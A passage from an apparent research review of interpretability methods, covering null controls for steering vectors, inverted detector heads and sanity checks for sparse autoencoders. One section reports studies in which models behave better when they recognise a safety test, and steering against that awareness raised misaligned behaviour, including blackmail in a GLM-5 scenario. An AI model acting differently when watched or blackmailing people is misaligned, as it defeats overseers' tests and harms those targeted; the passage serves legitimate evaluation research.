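These controls used a different kind of shuffle, though. In every block of 16 pairs, exactly eight kept their sign and eight had it flipped. If all the differences were equal, the signs would cancel and the shuffled vector would be zero instead of a copy of the original. This balanced shuffle keeps less of the original vector, so it looks like the better null, but it also gave the French vector an easier test than the one the anti-sycophancy vector failed. None of the three passes held under a check that slightly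 loosened the assumption that the pairs are interchangeable.

Shuffling can't help when something besides the named concept differs between the two sides of every pair. In a follow-up, the researchers built vectors from pairs of answers to factual claims, in which the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes". Such a vector could carry honesty or just the word "No". To separate these possibilities, they put each of 64 facts in two prompts, one where the user asserts something false and a mirrored one where the user is right. A vector for correcting errors should help in the first case and do no harm in the second.

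Testing two models with two ways of scoring answers gave four results. In all four, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, so a researcher who reported only that test would have counted four successes. But in three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right, which fits a vector for contradicting the user. The exception was Qwen on one of the two scores. When three people rated freely written answers, however, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to mistaken users, without losing accuracy with the others, and Qwen hardly changed.

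### A vector for the wrong task

*SteerCheck* shows that null vectors can work because they resemble the original. Nulls built for a different purpose partly avoid this problem. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used such nulls on function vectors, which are steering vectors for a task that a prompt demonstrates by example.

Their prompts listed ten worked examples, such as English words with Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, which hid the task from the model. A function vector averages the outputs of selected attention heads over 45 unshuffled prompts. Adding it to a shuffled prompt should let the model do the task again. A score of 0 meant no improvement, and a score of 1 meant as much improvement as pasting in the unshuffled prompt's activations at the steered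 layer and all later layers.

In Llama, the function vector for translating into Spanish scored 0.82, while four other vectors of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the function vector for putting verbs into the past tense scored 0.54 and a random direction scored 0.18, but the three remaining vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Two of those came from differences between intact and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success isn't surprising. The third was the function vector for another task, yet it pushed Qwen toward the right past-tense forms at least as well as the past-tense vector did. Comparing the past-tense vector only with the random direction would again have been misleading, because it scored three times as high.

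Even Llama's selective vector doesn't seem to recreate what the model does when it translates normally. The vectors were 26 times as long in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen, as the typical change in activation between a shuffled prompt and an intact one. Scaled down to that size, they scored about 0.02 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. Pasting the intact prompt's own activation into that one layer also had no effect. In a related test, Shih and colleagues kept the task and reassigned the output labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't switch with them, and part of it stayed tied to the same literal label. They examined one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked there. The model may also represent the task at other token positions.

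They also built a case in which an edit clearly did carry the intended content. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed one hidden bit of that state in the activations, leaving the written text alone. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for equivalent edits in random directions. When they swapped the next move, the model's next state changed to match, which a push toward a fixed answer couldn't have caused. In one version, steering with a function vector also produced the desired next state 64 percent of the time, but the change it made lay mostly outside the directions that held the state.

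This is much stronger evidence than a change in behavior, and it works because the rules of the game determine what should follow from each edit. Concepts like sycophancy have no such rules, although the mirrored prompts in *SteerCheck* are a step toward them.

The choice of measurement can also mislead, since measuring a steering vector's effect with the vector itself seems to overstate it. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered texts about a mathematical concept toward a broader one that includes it. The resulting text's projection onto the same vector rose by 0.21 standard deviations, but a second language model comparing the steered and unsteered texts detected practically no difference. When Gangloff instead inserted one sentence about the broader concept, the projection rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, yet the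 second model detected the change.

Subtracting the concept vector moved the judge's score 0.18 away from the concept, but subtracting random directions moved it 0.11. More than half of the effect might therefore be unrelated to the concept. The vectors do reflect how closely mathematical concepts are related, so Gangloff doesn't conclude that they carry no information. A direction may be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering the model. If so, weak steering is poor evidence that a vector doesn't carry the named concept, and strong steering can also be poor evidence that it does.

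### Steering a model that suspects a test

Developers have begun to rely on steering vectors in safety tests of new models, where a mislabeled vector could distort the conclusion. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so testers might see its ordinary behavior if they could suppress that recognition. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering with sparse autoencoder latents, and with contrasts such as fictional versus real scenarios, made the model say less often that it was in a test.

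Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one vector moderately increased misaligned behavior and reduced the model's remarks about being tested. The other vectors and random controls "had substantially smaller effects". The steered model misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

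Anthropic offered two explanations, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The first is that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. The second is that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would show the same caution in deployment. Both explanations assume that the vector weakened evaluation awareness without otherwise changing the model's caution. The random controls make it less likely that steering merely disrupted the model, but for the reasons above they can't rule out that the vector lowers caution in some other way. The awareness also may not have gone away. By thezvi's reading, steering reduced what the model said about tests without much affecting the awareness it didn't voice.

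The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. The scenario gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. The team steered all layers at once, using vectors built from contrasts between evaluation and deployment and vectors built from unrelated contrasts. One unrelated contrast was between a sentence about placing a book on the bottom shelf and a sentence about placing it on the top shelf.

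The book vector and an evaluation-awareness vector changed the rate of blackmail by comparable amounts, though Smith gives no rates, so it's hard to judge how close the match was. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf led to none and to frequent remarks that the situation was a test. The team checked mathematics and tool-use benchmarks to make sure that steering hadn't broken the model. Reversing the book vector reversed its effect, which undermines the common argument that such a reversal is evidence that a vector carries its named concept. A reversal is still good evidence against generic disruption.

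A control with a large effect is useful because it shows that the effect of the evaluation-awareness vector might not be specific. Smith's conclusion that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as controls, since they are evidently not neutral, therefore seems backwards. A sensible next step is to build many unrelated contrasts with the same recipe, match their strength, and see where the evaluation-awareness vector ranks among them. It would also help to report each one's cosine with that vector, because the book contrast may overlap with evaluation awareness by accident, as the shuffled vectors in *SteerCheck* overlapped with the original. GLM-5's remarks about testing under the book vector are consistent with such an overlap. If the overlap exists, awareness could still drive the blackmail rate, despite the vector's unrelated name. The team thinks that Anthropic's experiments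 probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

"Evaluation awareness" may not be a single concept. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between cases where Qwen3-32B writes in its reasoning that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions and cases where it writes that the user is testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case than in the second. A vector that changes the balance between the two could change behavior without making the model any less aware of a test.

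Splitting a contrast into parts can expose this kind of mixture. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that steering a model toward expecting an automated grader, and away from expecting a human evaluator, made it more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage. A commenter reran part of the work with separate vectors for the evaluator and the criterion. The power-seeking score was 19 without steering, 24 with a random vector, 33 with the original vector, 42 with the evaluator vector and 13 with the criterion vector. The original vector raised the score more than the random one did, so its effect looks fairly specific, but the split suggests that its name covers two parts with opposite effects.

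Researchers can also train a model so that they know how it would act if it didn't suspect a test, much as researchers planted hospital tags to check saliency maps. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed. This shows that steering can recover a known answer, though a planted habit may be easier to switch off than one that arises in ordinary training.

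*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Steering could supply an estimate, but given the GLM-5 result, testers would also need to steer with vectors from unrelated contrasts for comparison. They would also have to consider that models can sometimes detect steering, and *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out that this may itself alert the models that they are being tested.

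## Does a steering vector work on every input, and is it the only one that works?

Steering experiments usually report an average over many prompts. An average gain of 1 could mean that every prompt moved by 1, or that two thirds of them moved by 3 and the rest by −3. The difference matters to someone steering a model in a single conversation. If steering vectors share saliency maps' insensitivity to the input, many prompts should show no effect or the opposite of the intended one.

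### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested the recipe of Panickssery and colleagues on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most datasets covered a single trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths, then fitted a line to this difference as a function of strength. A negative slope means steering pushed the model away from the trait.

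On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. A vector unrelated to the trait should send about half of the questions the wrong way, so on those datasets the steering vector got the direction right hardly more often than chance.

The answer format explains part of this variation. Tan and colleagues randomized which letter stood for the trait so that the vector wouldn't just represent "A" or "B". The corrigibility vector still worked better when the wanted answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. Correcting for the model's usual preference for a letter doesn't help, because the bias is in how far steering moves the logits, not where they start. On many datasets, most of the variation between questions remained unexplained. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, which suggests that the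 cause is mostly the trait or the questions.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations. Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the same datasets, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 questions. Depending on the dataset, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on 3 to 50 percent of questions, and two properties of the training pairs predicted that percentage.

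One is how well the pairs agree on a direction. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the activations in pair $i$, and $v$ the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. If all the differences have the same length $L$, then

$$\|v\|=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\|v\|}=L\times(\text{average cosine between } d_i \text{ and } v).$$

When the differences between pairs point in different directions, they partly cancel and the vector is short. On the most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as the vector, so the average cosine was about 0.5. On the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below 0.25. Braun added each vector at its raw length, so the intervention was also weaker on the least steerable datasets. That could account for some of the smaller effects there, but not for the answers that steering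 moved in the wrong direction, since shortening a vector shouldn't reverse its effect.

The other predictor is how well the vector separates the positive activations from the negative ones. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations, the separation is

$$d'=\frac{|m_+-m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2+s_-^2)/2}}.$$

Datasets with a higher $d'$ had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way. This evidence is correlational and comes from one model. A plausible explanation is that if a trait has no single direction in the activations, no single vector can produce it on every input. But the sign-shuffled vectors in *SteerCheck* showed that agreement between pairs doesn't make a vector specific.

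Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including double spacing, talking like a pirate, deception and impersonating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly the generated text showed each one. The correlation between separation and average rating was −0.045 (p = 0.756).

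The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the spread, as $d'$ does. Two groups whose averages are 10 apart with a standard deviation of 20 have a $d'$ of 0.5, while two groups 2 apart with a standard deviation of 0.5 have a $d'$ of 4, yet the first pair ranks higher by raw difference. Their paper also describes the separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in the rated trait. They used the rating itself as the outcome, not the change from the unsteered model, so a behavior that the model shows anyway would count as a success.

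Their result is a good reason not to choose vectors by raw separation, but it is weak evidence against $d'$. The type of behavior was more informative about how well steering worked. Steering reached an average rating of 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits and 51.4 for public figures, perhaps because adding a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply facts about someone's life.

Pairs may differ because the contrast between them contains several concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between matched activations and recovered several components with distinguishable effects. A vector pointing from safe to unsafe responses contained components related to refusing requests, and removing them changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. If which components have an effect depends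 on the prompt, a vector that mixes them in fixed proportions will work on some prompts and backfire on others.

### Different vectors with the same average effect

Braun also built vectors from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The average cosine between two formats' vectors for the same trait ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular. No format was clearly the best, and traits that were easy to steer with one format were mostly easy to steer with the others. The formats' effects on individual questions agreed much less, and for some pairs of formats they were negatively correlated. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect but affect individual questions differently.

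Venkatesh and Kurapath make a stronger claim: for any steering vector, there are infinitely many others in different directions that no test of the outputs could tell apart from it. Their argument uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that lists how fast each logit changes with each number in the activation. For a small push, the logits $o$ become

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv.$$

Suppose there is a vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0=0$. Such vectors make up the null space of $J$. Adding one to $v$ changes nothing, because $J(v+v_0)=Jv$. Take an activation with two numbers, of which only the first affects the output:

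$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=J\begin{pmatrix}1\\5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ have the same effect, although their cosine is only $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.2. The vectors $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$ also have the same effect, although they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.92.

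The algebra is correct, but it applies only if the Jacobian's null space contains a nonzero vector, and in a real model it may not. Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical figures of 50,000 logits and 2,000 to 8,000 activation numbers. With so many more logits than activation numbers, every direction in the activations can affect some logit, and then the null space contains only the zero vector. They acknowledge this, and argue from measurements that far fewer directions affect the logits in real models.

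However, they measured the activations on 200 prompts, not the Jacobian. The activations varied noticeably in about 60 of the 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, and in 116 to 139 of the 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. But with one activation per prompt, the activations can't span more than 200 directions, so the method would have classed at least 95 percent of Llama's directions as null space whatever the model did with them.

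A direction in which the activations never vary can also have a large effect. In the example of the bank that hid its use of gender, the score changed fastest in a direction along which the applicants did not vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath say they did not verify that their estimated null space matches the Jacobian's.

A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Many directions may affect the logits only slightly, so adding a moderate amount of any one of them would have no noticeable effect. Their experiments are relevant to this version.

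### What the equivalence tests measured

In the main experiment, they built vectors for five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) and altered each by adding a random perpendicular vector of length one. They then used classifiers to score the trait in text generated with the original and altered vectors on 100 prompts. The average effect size (the difference in average score divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect.

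These effects are tiny. Two independent samples of 100 texts from the same model would differ by about 0.11 on average, in absolute value. But the added vectors were random and did not come from a null space. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to whatever direction raises a trait score, so it should have little effect on the score even if it changes the logits a lot. Adding it may also have barely changed the steering vector. If the original has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 produces a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.98.

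Their own logit measurements show that the random vectors were not in the null space. A null-space vector would not move the logits at all, but when they made the added vector as long as the steering vector, it moved the logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as the steering vector did.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different comparison: adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 27 to 53 percent less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Simple geometry predicts about that much. Replacing the vector removes its own effect as well as adding the random one's, and if the two effects are roughly perpendicular, the total follows Pythagoras. For formality in Llama, the steering vector moved the logits by 119 and the added vector by 64, so replacement should change them by

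$$\sqrt{119^2+64^2}\approx135.$$

The measured change was 137.

Another experiment compared the usual mean-difference vector with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, and the effect size between them was always below 0.27. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where the effect size was 0.19.

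A principal component has no natural sign, so unless a researcher orients it by some rule, +0.54 is an equally valid result and the reported cosine is less remarkable than it looks. The component may also reflect the topic of the prompts rather than sentiment. All these effect sizes compare one steered model with another, so they would be just as small if neither vector had changed the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their vectors do shift behavior, but effect sizes for both vectors against the unsteered model would make the comparison much more convincing. Reversing the principal component would also be a useful check, because if the sentiment score doesn't change, that vector wasn't steering sentiment.

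Equivalence also failed for some traits and prompts. On the kind of prompts used to build the vectors, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to the higher variance of the classifiers for these traits. But effect size is a difference divided by the spread, so higher variance alone should make it smaller.

The saliency example of adding the same function to every logit is a much cleaner case of non-identifiability, because the softmax cancels the addition exactly. For steering vectors, that cancellation can hide at most one direction, which would have to raise all the logits equally and may not exist.

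A better reason to expect many vectors with the same measured effect is that a behavior test usually reduces the output to a single average score. This reason doesn't depend on a null space. If $g$ is the gradient of the score, then for small pushes every vector with the same value of $g\cdot v$ raises the score equally. In a model with 4,096 activation numbers, the vector can vary in 4,095 dimensions without changing $g\cdot v$.

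This would explain why different prompt formats gave similar averages, and why a cosine of only 0.30 was enough for most of the effect in *SteerCheck*. It also suggests that measuring more than one number would help. Braun could distinguish the vectors from different formats by comparing their effects question by question.

### Good detectors that steer backward

The standard recipe assumes that if activations with a concept lie further along a vector than activations without it, adding the vector will promote the concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that meet this condition but suppress the concept when added.

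They studied the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for five concepts: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. They kept only heads whose mean-difference vector detected the concept well, with an AUROC of at least 0.85 for most concepts. They steered each head at more than 40 strengths and discarded the strengths at which the answers broke down. For each model and concept, they picked the three vectors with the strongest normal effect and the three with the strongest inverted effect, and remeasured these vectors on new questions.

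Many of the inverted effects held up. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the answers less wealth-seeking. Torop and colleagues selected extreme cases, so we can't tell how common heads with inverted effects are, but they found some for all 15 combinations of model and concept.

An invented circuit shows how this can happen. Let $c$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A head copies $c$ into its output $a$, and later layers compute the behavior as $2c-a$. Normally $a=c$, so the behavior also equals $c$, and $a$ predicts it perfectly. But if we add 1 to $a$ from outside, the behavior falls by 1, because the head suppresses the behavior even though it is active whenever the concept is present. Torop and colleagues don't claim to know the actual mechanism.

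One way to spot inverted vectors without generating any text is to steer one head and check how later heads' readings of the concept change. The readings tend to rise with a normal vector and fall with an inverted one. The sign of the average change correctly classified 82 percent of the 90 selected vectors.

They then used the check to correct inference-time intervention, an established method that steers the heads with the best detectors all at once. Reversing the vectors the check flagged improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 percent. All three exceptions were in Qwen.

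This limits how far separation can predict steering. The vectors behind the $d'$ result acted on the residual stream, at a layer that earlier researchers had chosen because steering worked there. On single heads, even excellent separation didn't guarantee that a vector had the right sign. An inverted vector can easily be repaired by reversing it, because its average effect is consistent. But if a vector moves 40 percent of questions the wrong way, reversing it would move the other 60 percent the wrong way instead.

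Yu and colleagues found reversals that depend on the question. Their probes for correctness had tracked an answer's mass, which is the total probability of all the texts that give that answer. They call this set of texts the answer's basin, and their account the answer-basin hypothesis. They also predict that steering along the direction such a probe finds favors whichever answer already has more mass.

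Suppose that steering multiplies the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities by 1.5. A correct answer that starts at 60 percent rises to about 65 percent, but one that starts at 40 percent falls to about 35 percent, so the same vector helps on one question and hurts on the other.

They tested this on Gemma 3 4B with questions about social bias and safety. For each dataset, they built one vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers, then split the test questions by which answer the unsteered model preferred. On both datasets, steering favored whichever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. General disruption seems an unlikely explanation, since it would be more likely to narrow the gap between the two answers than to widen it.

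The hypothesis might also explain some of the questions that moved the wrong way in the multiple-choice datasets. Sorting those questions by the model's initial preference would be an easy way to check. The hypothesis also fits the finding about agreement between pairs, because Yu and colleagues found that the activation differences were longer and more consistent when the gap in mass was larger.

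As with the probes, a separate direction for correctness may still exist. The researchers built one vector from pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer and another from pairs in which it preferred the wrong one. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, although both were correct minus wrong. If $c$ is the part due to correctness and $m$ the part due to mass, the vectors are roughly

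$$v_1=c+m,\qquad v_2=c-m.$$

Nearly opposite vectors mean that $m$ is much larger than $c$ in that plot. But the plot shows only the two directions in which the differences vary most, so a smaller $c$ could lie outside it. Averaging the two vectors would cancel $m$ and leave $c$, so steering with that average is one way to test for such a direction.

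## Do sparse autoencoder features depend on what the model learned?

Steering vectors pass the model randomization test automatically, but sparse autoencoders can fail it. Researchers can train an autoencoder on the activations of any network, including one that has learned nothing, and check whether the autoencoder's latents still look meaningful. Heap and colleagues did this with language models whose weights were random, which tests whether the latents depend on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values instead, which tests whether the latents depend on what the autoencoder learned.

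### Readable latents from random weights

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream at different layers. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activation has numbers, with 32 latents active at a time. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
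|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Initialization | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Fully re-randomized | Random | Random |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Noise control | New random numbers at every token | Trained |

In the re-randomized versions, each random matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaced, whereas weights at initialization can differ a lot in size from trained ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that this difference is why the re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialization did.

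The noise control gives each occurrence of a word a new embedding, so the embedding of "incredible" in one sentence is unrelated to its embedding in the next. Therefore, no description of the text should predict when a latent is active, and scores should be at chance.

For each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then received new examples with some tokens marked, and judged from the description whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The auto-interpretability score was the AUROC of these judgments.

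In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of both versions roughly equally well. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomized versions narrowed as the models grew. The prediction that readable latents would survive randomization therefore held best in the largest model tested.

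Individual latents show how a random network can score well. One latent from the 6.9-billion-parameter model at initialization was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a fully re-randomized version, responded to "Stark" in the name of an orchestra from Starkville, in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions", and in "Tony Stark". A random network gives every token its own embedding and passes much of it on, so an autoencoder can easily find directions for single words, and the resulting latents are easy to describe accurately.

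The score also did not reveal a serious defect in the autoencoder. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained some autoencoders with only twice as many latents as activation dimensions and 4 latents active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the larger autoencoders but had similar auto-interpretability scores. Undertraining did lower the score, which fell sharply in the later layers when they trained an autoencoder on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion.

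Sparse structure in language may explain the readable latents in a randomized transformer, since multiplying by a random matrix preserves that structure. Random networks may also create some sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed sparse artificial data and plain Gaussian noise through a small random network. Autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to rebuild the sparse data than the noise when applied to the network's inputs, but the difference was small when applied to its outputs. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more in a randomized transformer.

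### How many tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models' latents to be more abstract, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Take the examples that activate a latent most strongly, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t.$$

A latent active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits.

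The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. This fits the idea that a trained model builds more abstract concepts as it processes a text, while a random one mostly passes along the words.

But a latent can have high entropy without being abstract. The noise control had the highest entropy because its latents responded to tokens without any pattern. Entropy is more informative when combined with auto-interpretability. In the randomized versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description predicted its activity. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents scored high on both measures, meaning that they responded to many different tokens that a single description covered.

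Low entropy doesn't make a latent trivial, either. One latent in layer 8 of the trained model was active on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases like "Economic Development Authority". Its entropy would be low, but it seems to depend on context. A better test for such cases would check whether the latent is active every time its most frequent token appears or only in certain contexts.

Training a new autoencoder from a different random start is another way to tell trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents from random models can also have high auto-interpretability scores, but they do not reappear in the new autoencoder.

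### Where the trained model stood out

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had run a randomization test on a one-layer transformer before Heap and colleagues did. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical text, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would have.

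Heap and colleagues note that auto-interpretability scores did separate the trained and random versions of this model. That agrees with their own results for small models, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

Bricken and colleagues also tested the latents' effects on the output, which the text alone can't explain. They gave the language model Claude a description of each latent, based on when it is active, and asked whether the latent made particular tokens more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for individual neurons in the model being studied, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Switching off a latent for DNA sequences also made the studied model worse at predicting the rest of the sequence. A network whose later weights are random should fail such tests.

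Board games allow a stricter comparison, because the right concepts are known in advance. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on small transformers that predict moves in chess and Othello. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8 percent of the time. Its input lists only the moves, so it has to compute where the pieces are. The chess concepts include whether each of the twelve kinds of piece is on each of the 64 squares, which gives 768 concepts.

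Karvonen and colleagues defined two scores. Coverage finds the best single latent for each fact and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{i,t}F_1(f_i>t;\,g).$$

Here $G$ is the set of facts, $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $t$ is the threshold above which the latent counts as active. $F_1$ combines precision (how often the fact is true when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the fact is true). Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a fact with at least 95 percent precision. It then uses those latents to predict the boards in another 1,000 games.

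*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the best chess results:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In chess, the difference between trained and random models is very large. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language, where meaningful concepts tend to be rare and so already suit a sparse autoencoder. The scoring also differs. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents that only detected certain tokens. Such a latent gets full credit on an auto-interpretability score, but gets credit on the board scores only if it reveals where a piece is.

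Pieces that haven't moved can also inflate board reconstruction scores. At layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, reconstruction still reached 0.52 when it included pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces are still on those squares early in a game, so one can guess their positions without tracking the board, and a fair score has to exclude them.

Probes can read nearly all the board facts from the trained model's activations, but the best single latents reach a coverage of only 0.48. The autoencoder often failed to assign a separate latent to a fact the model had learned.

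### Looking for features that are known to exist

Korznikov and colleagues took the idea of a known answer further by making artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and called these the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then tested whether an autoencoder with 3,200 latents could find the directions. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

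When all features were equally common, two popular architectures, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet they had an explained variance of 0.67, meaning they reproduced 67 percent of the variation in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as seems likely in language, explained variance was 0.71, but three of the four architectures tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features (225 for JumpReLU and 297 for BatchTopK). The fourth, TopK, did much better.

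The recovered features were almost all among the most common, so the 9 percent figure understates their share of feature activity. Korznikov and colleagues spread the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. If BatchTopK found the 297 most common features, those make up about 60 percent of all feature activations. But this doesn't mitigate the result with equally common features, where the autoencoders reproduced two thirds of the variation despite finding almost none of the features.

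The task was also very hard. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and we already know all the true directions. The dot product of an activation with an active feature's direction is then about 1. With an inactive feature's direction, it is noise from the overlaps with the 20 active ones, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45.$$

In the artificial task, about 40 inactive features would read above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features. For the language model that Korznikov and colleagues studied, with 160 active latents out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives only about 5 false readings. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how many features a real model has, but the artificial task may well be harder than the real one.

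Heap and colleagues tried an easier version, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about 5 active at a time. With the right sparsity penalty, their autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly.

On a newer synthetic benchmark with correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues again found that recovery depended on the architecture. A TopK autoencoder and a BatchTopK autoencoder had nearly the same explained variance, 0.897 and 0.891, but their average best cosines with the true features were 0.644 and 0.489. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder found the true features.

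### How closely do the frozen baselines match?

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In three baselines, they restricted either the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, or the decoder, which holds the latents' directions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
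- The frozen encoder has random encoder vectors, and only the activation thresholds and decoder directions learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and may move them, as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

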